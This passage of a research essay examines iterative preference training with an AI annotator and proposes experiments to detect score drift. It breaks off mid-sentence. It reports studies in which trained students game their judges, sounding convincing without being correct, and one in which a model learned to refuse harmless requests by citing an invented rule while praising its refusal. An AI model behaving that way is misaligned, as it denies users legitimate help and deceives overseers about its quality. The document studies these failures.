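The second step shows that the number of pairs favouring the teacher can fall even when its average score doesn't. In the Mistral run, the teacher's average score rose slightly between the second and third rounds, but the number of pairs in its favour fell by 69%. In Rosset and colleagues' restricted run, which allows only pairs that favour the teacher, its score also rose, while the number of pairs fell from 17,500 to 9,900. A falling teacher average can't be the main cause of these drops. The student's scores rose in both runs, but they too depend on the other answers in the query,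 so the drops don't measure how much the student really improved.

The Llama run shows that average scores are a poor guide to the number of training pairs of each kind. Between the second and third rounds, the student's average rose and the teacher's fell, which should have produced more pairs in which the student beats the teacher. Instead, the number of those pairs fell by a third, and the other two kinds also became rarer. The six scores on each prompt may have moved closer together, leaving fewer gaps large enough to form a pair. GPT-4o may also have returned more incomplete replies, but Tsai and colleagues don't report how many it returned in each round.

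The total number of new pairs isn't a clear sign of trouble either. Rosset and colleagues note that it tends to decrease as the student improves, but they can't tell how this relates to quality. In their main run, the total rose from 60,800 to 102,600 and then fell to 50,400.

### Old pairs with old labels

The student also trains on pairs from earlier rounds, which keep their original labels. In the 2026 procedure, the limits of 30% and 15% on this reuse apply to the earlier rounds' entire training sets, which already contain reused pairs, so the reuse is larger than a reader might assume from the percentages. As the number of new pairs shrinks, old pairs make up more of the data.

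If the Llama run reused as many pairs as the limits allow, its second training set had about 53,000 pairs, of which 14,700 came from the first round. The third then had about 44,600:

| Origin of the pairs | Number in the third training set | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Third round | 21,400 | 48% |
| Second round | 11,500 | 26% |
| First round | 11,800 | 26% |

More than half of the third round's training data would then have labels from earlier rounds. If the reused pairs are a random sample, reuse raises the share of pairs that favour the teacher from 28% to about 36%, and roughly six in ten of the pairs favouring the teacher come from earlier rounds.

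The student thus learns at the same time from first-round pairs, in which the teacher's answer usually wins, and third-round pairs, in which it loses more often than it wins. Both sets of labels can be correct, because a teacher answer may be better than an early student answer and worse than a late one. The labels also never conflict on the same prompt, because each prompt gets new answers in only one round.

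Mixing becomes a problem if the annotator's standard has shifted. An answer with a certain fault might have scored 5 beside weak answers in the first round and become the preferred answer in a pair. By the third round, an answer with the same fault might score 4 beside strong answers, too low to be preferred. The training objective treats the old pair like any other and doesn't account for the other answers scored alongside it.

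To put old and new labels on a common standard, researchers would have to sample the new student's answers to the old prompts and have the annotator score them beside the old answers. Scoring the old queries again unchanged would give the same scores, apart from noise, because the annotator would see the same six answers.

The one experiment on reusing old pairs favours keeping them. Tsai and colleagues trained a Llama student without reuse, starting from a version already trained to imitate highly rated answers. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 35.0%, compared with 44.9% for the closest matching run with reuse. They suggest that without the old pairs, a student may return to faults that earlier training had suppressed. The old labels can help prevent this even if they reflect a different standard from the new ones, so the result doesn't show that the two sets of labels share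 a standard.

### Rules that trust the teacher

Both groups also tried rules that limit the influence of the scores. One rule always ranks the teacher answer above every student answer. It doesn't use the annotator, so score drift can't affect it. Under the other, the restricted rule, a drop in the teacher's score can remove pairs that favour the teacher but can't create pairs against it, whereas under the full rule it can do both.

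If the drifted scores produced mostly harmful labels, the full rule should do worst. It did best on the length-controlled win rate in both studies:

| Rule | Tsai and colleagues, Llama: length-controlled / raw | Rosset and colleagues: length-controlled / raw |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 43.9% / 41.8% | 22.6% / 25.0% |
| Only pairs that favour the teacher | 38.0% / 38.6% | 21.6% / 19.2% |
| Teacher always preferred | 35.2% / 42.0% | 16.2% / 16.1% |

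The opponent was GPT-4o in the 2026 study and GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 study, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

These differences are uncertain. Each 2026 result comes from a single training run, and the researchers don't know how much repeated runs would vary. Three of their Llama runs used the full rule with a two-point margin and five student answers, and reached 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The lowest came from separate scripts that capped training steps, so the 7.6-point spread isn't due to chance alone, but it is larger than the full rule's 5.9-point lead over the restricted rule. By raw win rate, the full rule has no advantage over always preferring the teacher. The student trained with the full rule also wrote the longest answers of the three, so its lead depends on a length adjustment that may not hold for such long texts. In the 2024 study, the full rule's length-controlled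 lead over the restricted rule was only one point.

Even if the full rule's lead were secure, it would not show that the drifted labels are right, because the full rule also adds pairs between two student answers, which the other two rules exclude. These made up 61% of the second round's new pairs in the 2024 run. A lower score for the teacher alone doesn't affect them, so they could produce the whole benefit even if the pairs against the teacher had no effect or did some harm.

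The rule that always prefers the teacher also produces wrong labels, because it marks a student answer as worse even when it is better. In the third round of Rosset and colleagues' restricted run, only 9,900 pairs met the requirements in the teacher's favour, while the always-prefer-the-teacher rule would have created about 100,000. Most of the other 90,000 would not have been reversed labels, since on an average prompt 1.31 of the five student answers (26%) outscored the teacher's. In the rest of those pairs, the student's answer tied with the teacher's or lost without meeting the margin or threshold. Another rule can therefore outperform this one, which mislabels about a quarter of its pairs, and still mislabel many itself.

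Rosset and colleagues conclude that the student must be able to learn from its wins over the teacher, and note that such wins made up over 64% of the new pairs in the third round. That figure comes from the annotator's scores, so it can't confirm them. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the benchmark, so the benchmark isn't an independent check either. If GPT-4o undervalues the teacher's answers for a reason unrelated to quality, the student may learn the same preference and score higher on the benchmark because of it.

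Neither group trained a student with the full rule on scores with the drift removed. Such a run would keep the pairs between student answers and change only the labels in question, so it could show whether the drift affects what the student learns.

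## Whether the student's gain on the teacher is real

The most serious explanation for the falling teacher scores is that the student learns to produce whatever the annotator overrates. Its answers would then score higher without getting better, and the teacher would fall behind only in the annotator's scores. Testing this requires evidence other than the training scores, such as benchmarks, questions with known answers and human ratings.

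### Training scores beside benchmark results

At first sight, the benchmarks support the suspicion that the student's gain on the teacher is not real. In the third round of the main run by Rosset and colleagues, the annotator gave the student an average of 5.25 points and the teacher 4.59. Yet the resulting student won only 24.97% of its AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, the teacher model. In the Llama run by Tsai and colleagues, the student led by 0.26 points in the third round, and the final student won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. Its win rate of 48.3%, with a standard error of 1.8 points, is indistinguishable from an even result.

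But the two measures differ in many ways that have nothing to do with overrating:

| | Training scores | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 20,000 per round, from UltraFeedback | 805, from a separate collection |
| Judge's task | Score each answer from 0 to 6 with the rubric | Choose between two answers |
| Answers in a query | Six | Two |
| Student's answers | Five per prompt, sampled with some randomness | One per prompt, with almost no randomness in the 2026 study |
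| Student tested | The one that enters the round | The one that comes out of it |
| Summary | Average score | Share of comparisons won |

The mismatch in the student tested is easy to remove, because every student that entered a round also has a benchmark result. For the 2024 run, Tsai and colleagues put the win rates after the first two rounds of training at about 10% and 21%. The table sets each student's lead over the teacher in training beside the same student's raw win rate against the teacher model:

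| Run | Student's lead in points, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Same student's win rate, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | −1.53 / −0.01 / +0.66 | 7% / about 10% / about 21% |
| Tsai and colleagues, Llama | −1.58 / +0.01 / +0.26 | 36% / 43% / 45% |
| Tsai and colleagues, Mistral | −1.55 / −0.70 / −0.53 | 5% / 11% / 13% |

Before any training, Llama and Mistral trailed the teacher by almost the same number of points, but Llama won 36% of its comparisons and Mistral 5%. Both had the same annotator, benchmark judge and opponent. Neither student could yet have learned what the annotator overrates, so something else must explain why such similar point gaps came with such different win rates. Llama's sampled answers may have included some badly broken ones, since the rejected answers in its first-round pairs averaged only 1.68 points, compared with 2.60 for Mistral. Broken answers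 would lower Llama's average score, but they may be rarer on the benchmark, where the model answers with almost no randomness.

Within each run, the student's lead over the teacher and its win rate rise together, though not in proportion. In the first step, Rosset and colleagues' student gained 1.52 points on the teacher, but its win rate rose by only about three percentage points. An answer that improves from 1 point to 4 gains a lot on the rubric but still loses to a good answer from GPT-4 Turbo.

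The student can also lead in average score without winning most comparisons. In the third round of the 2024 run, only 38% of student answers outscored the teacher's. Rosset and colleagues also report a "best-of-n" win rate of 43.6%. If this is the share of prompts on which the best student answer outscored the teacher's, the student's overall lead of 0.66 points came entirely from those prompts, where it led by at least 1.5 points on average. On each of those prompts, an average of 4.4 of the five student answers would have beaten the teacher's. This suggests that the teacher's answer scored low, perhaps because it made a mistake or refused the request, rather than that the student got one lucky answer. Reading a sample of these teacher answers would show whether they deserved their low scores.

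The benchmark results therefore don't show that the annotator overrated the student, but they do show that the student's 0.66-point lead doesn't mean it is better than GPT-4 Turbo in general.

### Six tests with known answers

Rosset and colleagues also ran their students on six standard tests that need no AI judge, because each question has a correct answer:

| Test | Before training | After three rounds |
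|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.635 | 0.542 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.609 | 0.672 |
| HellaSwag (continuing everyday descriptions) | 0.818 | 0.852 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.489 | 0.606 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Average | 0.652 | 0.675 |

The average rises even though the mathematics score falls. Almost all of the rise comes from TruthfulQA, and the average of the other five tests rises only from 0.683 to 0.688. The fall on GSM8K amounts to about 120 fewer correct answers on the full test of 1,319 problems. This is too large to be noise, since chance would typically shift the result by fewer than 20. Two thirds of the loss came in the first round of training, which also increased answer length the most.

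This pattern could mean that the student learned to sound right instead of being right, but a run by Rosset and colleagues that always preferred the teacher's answer makes that less likely. That student was trained without the annotator's scores, and it did even worse on GSM8K (0.448) and almost as well on TruthfulQA (0.601). The largest loss and the largest gain therefore both appear without the annotator's influence, and may come from training on pairs of long written answers in general. The test format may also contribute, because a student trained to write full explanations may give a correct result in a form that the automatic marking misses.

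Tsai and colleagues ran no such tests, so nobody knows whether their students lost mathematical ability as well.

### How a student over-optimises its judge

The suspicion has a well-studied mechanism behind it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score for an answer *y* into three parts, which in the notation used earlier are

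$$s(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here *q* is the answer's true quality, *b* is what the judge adds or subtracts for features other than quality, and *ε* is random error. Suppose one answer has a quality of 5 and no bonus, and another has a quality of 4 but a confident tone that earns it 1.5 points. The worse answer scores 5.5, so the judge prefers it. Over thousands of pairs, random errors mostly cancel out because they favour no particular kind of answer, but confident answers receive the bonus every time, so the student learns to sound confident.

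Early in training, a weak student can gain points most easily by improving its answers, for instance by no longer repeating itself. Once those improvements run out, raising *b* may be the easier way to gain. The 2026 paper uses the term *reward hacking* when the average of *b* rises during training. *Over-optimisation* is the point at which further training raises the judge's score but leaves quality unchanged or even lowers it.

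Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in a classic 2022 study. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained models to score well on weaker imitations of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the result as showing that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from the gold model. More recent experiments have replaced the reward model with an AI judge that reads and scores answers, as the annotator does.

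### Rising verdicts and flat accuracy in mathematics

The closest parallel to the training rounds is an experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which also used DPO. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer GSM8K problems without working through them first, which kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

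In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from preference training itself.

Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. A Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. A second AI judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because different judges can accept the same plausible mistakes.

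Zhou also derives a limit on how much a judge can overstate accuracy. The judge can do so only by accepting wrong answers, so if a share *a* of the answers is correct, the overstatement can't exceed 1 − *a*. With step-by-step reasoning, the models started at 76–88% accuracy and the overstatement was only 9–13 percentage points. Open-ended requests have no such accuracy figure, but the same logic suggests that a student can gain more from persuasion when many of its answers are flawed. The students in the two training studies averaged about 3.3 to 3.5 points out of 6 in their first round, which left plenty of room for such gains.

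Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning instead of DPO and a judge separate from the student. Across 12 combinations of student and judge, average accuracy on unseen GSM8K problems never rose more than 0.04 above its starting point. In one combination, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of a small student's answers at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while the student's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A typical accepted answer got every step right until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

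The control is less clear here than in Zhou's experiment. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger student's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so its lack of progress when judges supplied the reward can be attributed to their verdicts. The smaller student made no clear progress with either reward, and may have been unable to learn more in the time available.

More capable judges were harder to fool. Wang measured how much the training raised the rate of wrongly accepted answers, as a share of the most it could have risen. The share was about 97% for Qwen judges with 1.5 billion parameters and about 40% for those with 7 billion. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are much more capable than either, which should reduce the problem in the training rounds. But they had to judge essays, advice and explanations, where mistakes are harder to identify than in arithmetic.

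### Open-ended answers and stronger judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. One AI grader decided which criteria an answer met, and a panel of three frontier models from different companies later checked its decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the student's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected.

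With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the student's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

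The grader's most common mistake was to give full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. This accounted for 36% of the wrongly credited cases. The same mistake could easily happen with the six-point rubric, because its fifth point combines several requirements.

A better grader didn't fully solve the problem. Judges who had the list of criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. They satisfied the written criteria, which left out much of what makes an answer good.

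In some experiments, an independent judge did not confirm the student's gain. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When students were trained against judges that gave a score directly, those judges eventually scored them close to the maximum of 9, but their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Using larger judges of this kind only delayed the decline.

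When judges reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard judge's scores rose too. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that a student based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. It scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of several frontier models. Neither training group reports anything so extreme, but the case shows that a model can have a high win rate under a second AI judge while giving useless answers.

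Milder forms of self-praise also earn points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) flagged training answers that included claims of their own correctness and had a model regrade them with instructions not to reward such claims. Their average score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. The drop covers only flagged answers, and stricter instructions may lower scores for other reasons too. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), randomly omitting some criteria at each training step narrowed the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, which suggests that a fixed rubric is easier to exploit. The six-point rubric was fixed across all rounds.

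### What human readers found

All these checks use either correct answers or other AI models. Human ratings of models trained against an AI judge seem to be rare, and neither training group collected any. The closest human evidence comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which a model repeatedly revised its text in response to a judge's feedback.

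The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both author and judge. It revised 23 college application essays five times each, under four settings that varied how many earlier drafts the author and the judge could see. The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, and three of them graded each version on the same ten-point rubric that the judge used. No one graded two versions from the same series. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which declined in the last revisions. Human and judge scores both rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores rose towards the end.

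The researchers also gave each essay to a fresh copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the model could grade the essays sensibly, and the inflation depended on what else was in its context. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. These results are encouraging for the training rounds, where the annotator sees no history and the student never sees the annotator's comments. But training can build an annotator's preferences into a student permanently, and the essay experiment did not test this because repeated revision leaves the model itself unchanged.

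### Evidence that the students improved

Against all this stands the plain fact that the students did better on benchmarks. Length-controlled win rates, which adjust for longer answers, rose in both studies:

| Student | Annotator | Opponent | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 45.3% |
| Llama | GPT-4o | GPT-4-0613 | 49.6% | 70.2% |
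| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 40.1% |
| Mistral | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| Mistral | GPT-4o | GPT-4-0613 | 18.4% | 38.2% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 16.3% |

GPT-4-0613 is an older OpenAI model. The rows with open-weight annotators are the most informative, because the student trained on an open-weight model's scores and GPT-4o judged the result. The Llama student kept 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o as annotator, and the Mistral student kept 82%. If the students had learned only GPT-4o's particular preferences, changing the annotator should have removed most of the gain. The test isn't fully independent, because Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the teacher answers in these runs, and Zhou's results show that judges can share blind spots.

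One result is evidence against a real gain. In its last round with GPT-4o as annotator, the Mistral student's raw win rate rose from 13.5% to 18.5% against GPT-4o but fell from 40.2% to 37.9% against GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the student may have become more like GPT-4o, and that the judge might score this similarity differently depending on the opponent. However, the decline is small enough to be due to chance.

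A student could well beat its teacher on some prompts. It learns from comparisons, including those between its own better and worse answers, and not only by copying the teacher, so it isn't limited to the teacher's level. The Llama student's 388 wins were against GPT-4o's answers with GPT-4o as the judge, so any bias toward the judge's own writing should have counted against the student. Longer answers may have helped the student, but its length-controlled win rate of 45.3% still implies that it won on a large share of prompts. However, a win judged by GPT-4o is evidence of what GPT-4o prefers, not necessarily of which answer is better. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model that gave the same specially crafted answer to every prompt reached 86.5% on this benchmark.

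Some research suggests that training in rounds may limit over-optimisation. In simulations with a gold-standard reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the problem shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, with improvements levelling off after three rounds. This is little reassurance here, because the annotator stays the same in every round and isn't retrained to catch new ways the student exploits its weaknesses. Human raters mostly agreed with an AI judge in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), which used the judge to search for better prompts. Ten volunteers compared two outputs on each of 20 examples, without knowing which was which, and on average 87% of them preferred the one the judge had scored higher. The test was small, and searching over prompts exploits a judge's weaknesses less than training does.

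### Why the teacher's score can't settle it

Like self-preference, over-optimisation can lower the teacher's score only through a contrast effect, and an undeserved gain by the student then lowers it as much as a real gain of the same size. With the contrast coefficient of 0.25 used earlier, the student must gain about 1.5 points for the teacher's score to fall by 0.37, and any share of that gain could be undeserved.

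A steady teacher score would not show that the student's gain is real either. Zhou's and Wang's judges scored each answer on its own, so a fixed teacher answer would have kept the same score, apart from noise, even while the judges accepted more and more wrong answers from the student.

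## How to test whether the labels stay valid

In the published runs, the student and the prompts changed together in every round. The annotator could have changed as well, because a provider can update a model that it hosts. A test has to vary the student, the prompts and the annotator separately. It also needs human readers, because nobody can tell from the annotator's scores alone whether they are correct.

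### A fixed set of prompts

Before training, the researchers set aside 784 prompts that no student trains on, and the teacher writes one answer to each. At the start of each round, the current student writes five answers to each of these prompts, and the researchers save them. The stored answers from the two studies can't be used for this because each student answered only its own third of the prompts. If the two groups kept the students, those students could still answer a common set.

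The annotator's version, instructions and settings stay the same throughout. An open-weight annotator such as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is safer than a hosted one, because the researchers can keep a copy of it. In each round, the annotator scores every teacher answer in four contexts:

- alone
- beside the first-round student's five answers
- beside the current student's five answers
- beside five answers from the current student that are about as long as the first-round answers

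In the first round, the current student is the first-round student, so there are only two contexts. Guerra and colleagues similarly had judges rate the same answer with and without peers' statements. The 2024 study came close to this comparison by accident, because its two runs placed different students' answers beside the teacher's in the same round.

In the side-by-side queries, the teacher answer takes each of the six places in turn while the student answers keep their order. That makes seven queries per prompt in the first round and 19 in each later round, or 35,280 in total. The researchers also repeat a random tenth of the queries word for word to measure how much the scores vary by chance. A second annotator, from a company unrelated to the teacher's, then scores everything again.

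The length-matched answers need the most care. If the student now writes 600 words where it used to write 160, the researchers might sample 30 answers per prompt and keep the five closest to the old length. Some of those may be short because the student refused or left something out. The annotator should also score each matched and ordinary answer on its own, and the comparison should use only prompts on which the two sets score about equally. This adds 15,680 queries, bringing the total for one annotator to about 51,000 before repeats, compared with 64,000 for scoring a full training run.

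### The regression

A regression separates the influences on the teacher's score:

$$s_{itcp}=u_i+\rho_t+\gamma_c+\pi_p+(\rho\gamma)_{tc}+(\rho\pi)_{tp}+(\gamma\pi)_{cp}+(\rho\gamma\pi)_{tcp}+\varepsilon_{itcp}$$

Here *s* is the score that the teacher answer to prompt *i* receives in round *t*, context *c* and place *p*. The term *u*ᵢ covers everything that stays the same about the prompt and its teacher answer. The terms *ρ*, *γ* and *π* are the separate effects of round, context and place, and *ε* is noise. The terms in brackets are interactions, which measure how much one effect depends on another. For example, (*ργ*)ₜ꜀ is the additional change in round *t* that occurs only in context *c*.

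The first round is the baseline, so *ρ* and every interaction with round are zero there. The place effects average zero over the six places, and an answer scored alone has none. Between the first and second rounds, the score of a teacher answer in last place beside the current student's answers then changes by

$$\rho_2+(\rho\gamma)_{2,\text{current}}+(\rho\pi)_{2,6}+(\rho\gamma\pi)_{2,\text{current},6}$$

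Suppose the estimates are −0.05, −0.20, 0 and −0.05. The teacher's score has then fallen by 0.30 points on the fixed prompts. The change in the annotator accounts for 0.05 of this drop, and better student answers account for 0.20, regardless of the teacher answer's position. The other 0.05 arises because being in last place now lowers the score more. If the teacher's score fell by 0.37 on the training prompts in the same run, the extra 0.07 comes from the change of prompts.

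This regression treats scores as if they could take any value, but they are whole numbers and stop at 6. Educational testing has a standard alternative, the many-facet Rasch model. It describes the odds of each score against the next lower one:

$$\log\frac{P(s=k)}{P(s=k-1)}=q-h-d_k$$

The three terms on the right are the answer's quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the step up to score *k*. The severity *h* can depend on round, context and place. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds a term that lets the level of the previous script shift a rater's severity on the next one. Rotating the places makes this effect measurable too, because the teacher answer follows a different student answer each time.

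### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Teacher's score on the fixed set | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Steady in every context | Falls on the training prompts, even when the annotator scores the answers alone |
| Changed annotator | Falls alone and beside first-round answers | Word-for-word repeats of old queries get lower scores |
| Contrast effect | Falls only beside current answers | Similar fall in all six places and beside length-matched answers |
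| Position bias | Falls beside current answers, but only in some places | Steady or rising in the other places |
| Length bias | Falls beside current answers | Steady beside length-matched answers of equal quality |
| Resemblance to the annotator | Falls beside current answers, whatever their length | Smaller fall with the unrelated annotator |

Several causes may act at once, in which case the regression gives the size of each. Some patterns need closer checking. For example, a new version of the annotator might react more strongly to the other answers in a query without becoming stricter in general. The teacher's answer would then get the same score as before when scored alone, but a lower score beside the old first-round answers, even though that query had not changed.

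A smaller fall with the unrelated annotator doesn't prove that resemblance is the cause, because annotators differ in how much they react to other answers. To separate these explanations, both annotators can score the teacher answers beside answers from a strong model that has no connection with either of them. If the unrelated annotator again lowers the teacher's scores less, it has a weaker contrast effect.

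The experiment can't tell whether the student deserved its gain, since real and undeserved gains both produce the pattern in the contrast row.

### How many prompts it takes

Because the same teacher answer appears in every context, the researchers can compare its scores pairwise, which removes the differences between prompts. The number of prompts they need is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

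where *δ* is the smallest shift worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference between two scores of the same answer. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 784.

Researchers would need only 58 prompts to detect a fall as large as the 0.37 points in Rosset and colleagues' first step. They need more prompts to detect an interaction than a single difference of the same size, because an interaction compares one difference with another. If the two differences vary independently, detecting an interaction of 0.1 points takes 1,568 prompts. With 784 prompts, the smallest interaction the researchers could reliably detect is about 0.14 points.

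Comparing the prompts of two rounds also takes more prompts, since different prompts can't form pairs. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,568 prompts from each round. Over three rounds, that is 4,704 short queries with one teacher answer each. The test needs no student answers, so anyone who still has the teacher answers could run it. It would show directly whether the later prompts were harder for the teacher.

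### How testing organisations detect drift

Organisations that mark essays have a similar problem. If the average mark rises between two years, the pupils may have improved or the markers may have become more lenient. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes the usual check, trend scoring. The current markers re-mark a sample of the old scripts, and analysts compare the new marks with the originals by the share that agree exactly or by a *t*-test on the averages.

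The choice of scripts to re-score affects the result. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, compared the usual analysis with one that accounts for how the old scripts were selected, and only the second was effective. If researchers re-scored only the teacher answers that got a 6 in the first round, the average would fall even if the annotator hadn't changed, because some of those answers got their 6 by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the fixed prompts before they see any scores.

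An old script that markers score again is an *anchor*, a fixed point that links two scales. The teacher answers would make good anchors because their text never changes. They can't be used as anchors in the published runs, because the annotator scored each of them only once.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tried anchors with AI judges by having twelve models score the same Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. In all five pairs of an older and a newer model, the average score shifted, by 19 to 133 points. Scaled to the six-point rubric, those shifts are 0.1 to 0.8 points, and three of the five exceed the 0.37-point fall. A change of annotator version could therefore be large enough to explain the whole fall, though this doesn't show that the version changed.

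Re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest took about 100. One provider also withdrew a judge during the study, which Sunkavalli noticed through a set of 12 essays that every judge scored at intervals. The tests with 20 and 100 essays weren't part of the registered plan, and all the judges ran on one platform, so the exact numbers may not carry over to another annotator.

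### Shifts that are not the same everywhere

Testing researchers say that a test has *measurement invariance* if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to and whenever they take it. For the annotator, the condition is

$$P(s\mid q,t,c)=P(s\mid q)$$

The score *s* can depend on the answer's quality *q*, but it should not depend on the round *t* or the context *c*. The teacher answers average close to 5, so they test this only for good answers. If the annotator lowers its scores only for good answers, the gaps between scores shrink and fewer pairs reach the margin, but if it lowers all scores equally, the gaps stay the same. The fixed set also needs weak answers to distinguish these cases, and the saved first-round student answers can provide them.

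Some evidence suggests that AI judges shift unevenly. On two of the four English essay sets that Sunkavalli examined, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human markers. Another set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. Adding the same correction to every score would therefore not always fix the scale.

A shift in scores can also be real but unimportant. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research from 2019 on human markers whose standards had drifted. The drift changed pupils' final scores by less than one point on scales with a range of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company with an interest in reassuring results, but the general point holds. In the training rounds, a shift matters to the extent that it changes preference pairs. Researchers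 can measure this by applying the selection rule to the side-by-side scores of six answers, then to the scores the same answers get alone, and counting the pairs that disappear or reverse.

### A stable annotator can still be wrong

*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) defines validity by whether decisions based on test scores lead to the intended outcomes. In the training rounds, the decision is which of two answers the student should learn from. The teacher's score alone doesn't show whether that decision is right. It can stay at 5 while the annotator gives a wrong student answer 6, and it can drop to 4 because the student's answer really is better.

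*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) documented this gap between stability and correctness in about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models on three benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192. Since each pair appeared in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

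GPT-4o, the annotator in the main 2026 runs, did better on position, with a bias of 0.045. On JudgeBench, which consists of pairs with an objectively correct choice, it chose correctly in only 66.7% of cases. The researchers also report Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o reached 0.309. Most UltraFeedback requests are probably easier to judge than these items, which are difficult by design, but the later rounds also contain many close comparisons.

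The κ values for MT-Bench are less convincing. GPT-4o agreed with human choices in 83.2% of cases, yet its κ is only 0.451. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with their assumed chance level of one third, their formula gives 0.75. They left ties out of the percentage, and a likely explanation is that they included them when calculating κ. Anyone checking training labels should compute both measures on the same pairs.

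### Human agreement in every round

Researchers can check some labels without human raters by counting how often the annotator prefers a wrong answer to a question with a known answer. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA and from FalseQA, a collection of questions with false premises, according to Tsai and colleagues. In a similar check by Guerra and colleagues, judges working without a reference answer gave the correct answer 4 or 5 points out of 5 only 73.3% of the time.

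For advice, stories and explanations, people have to compare the answers. In every round, they should judge pairs of one student answer and one teacher answer to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which. The annotator's agreement with people in the first round doesn't carry over to the third, because by then the student writes different answers, has trained on the annotator's preferences and may have learned to exploit its weaknesses. Agreement on a public benchmark carries over even less. The pairs should be a random sample of all student and teacher answers, including those the selection rule rejects.

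To detect a fall in agreement from 75% to 70%, with the same error rates as before, researchers need

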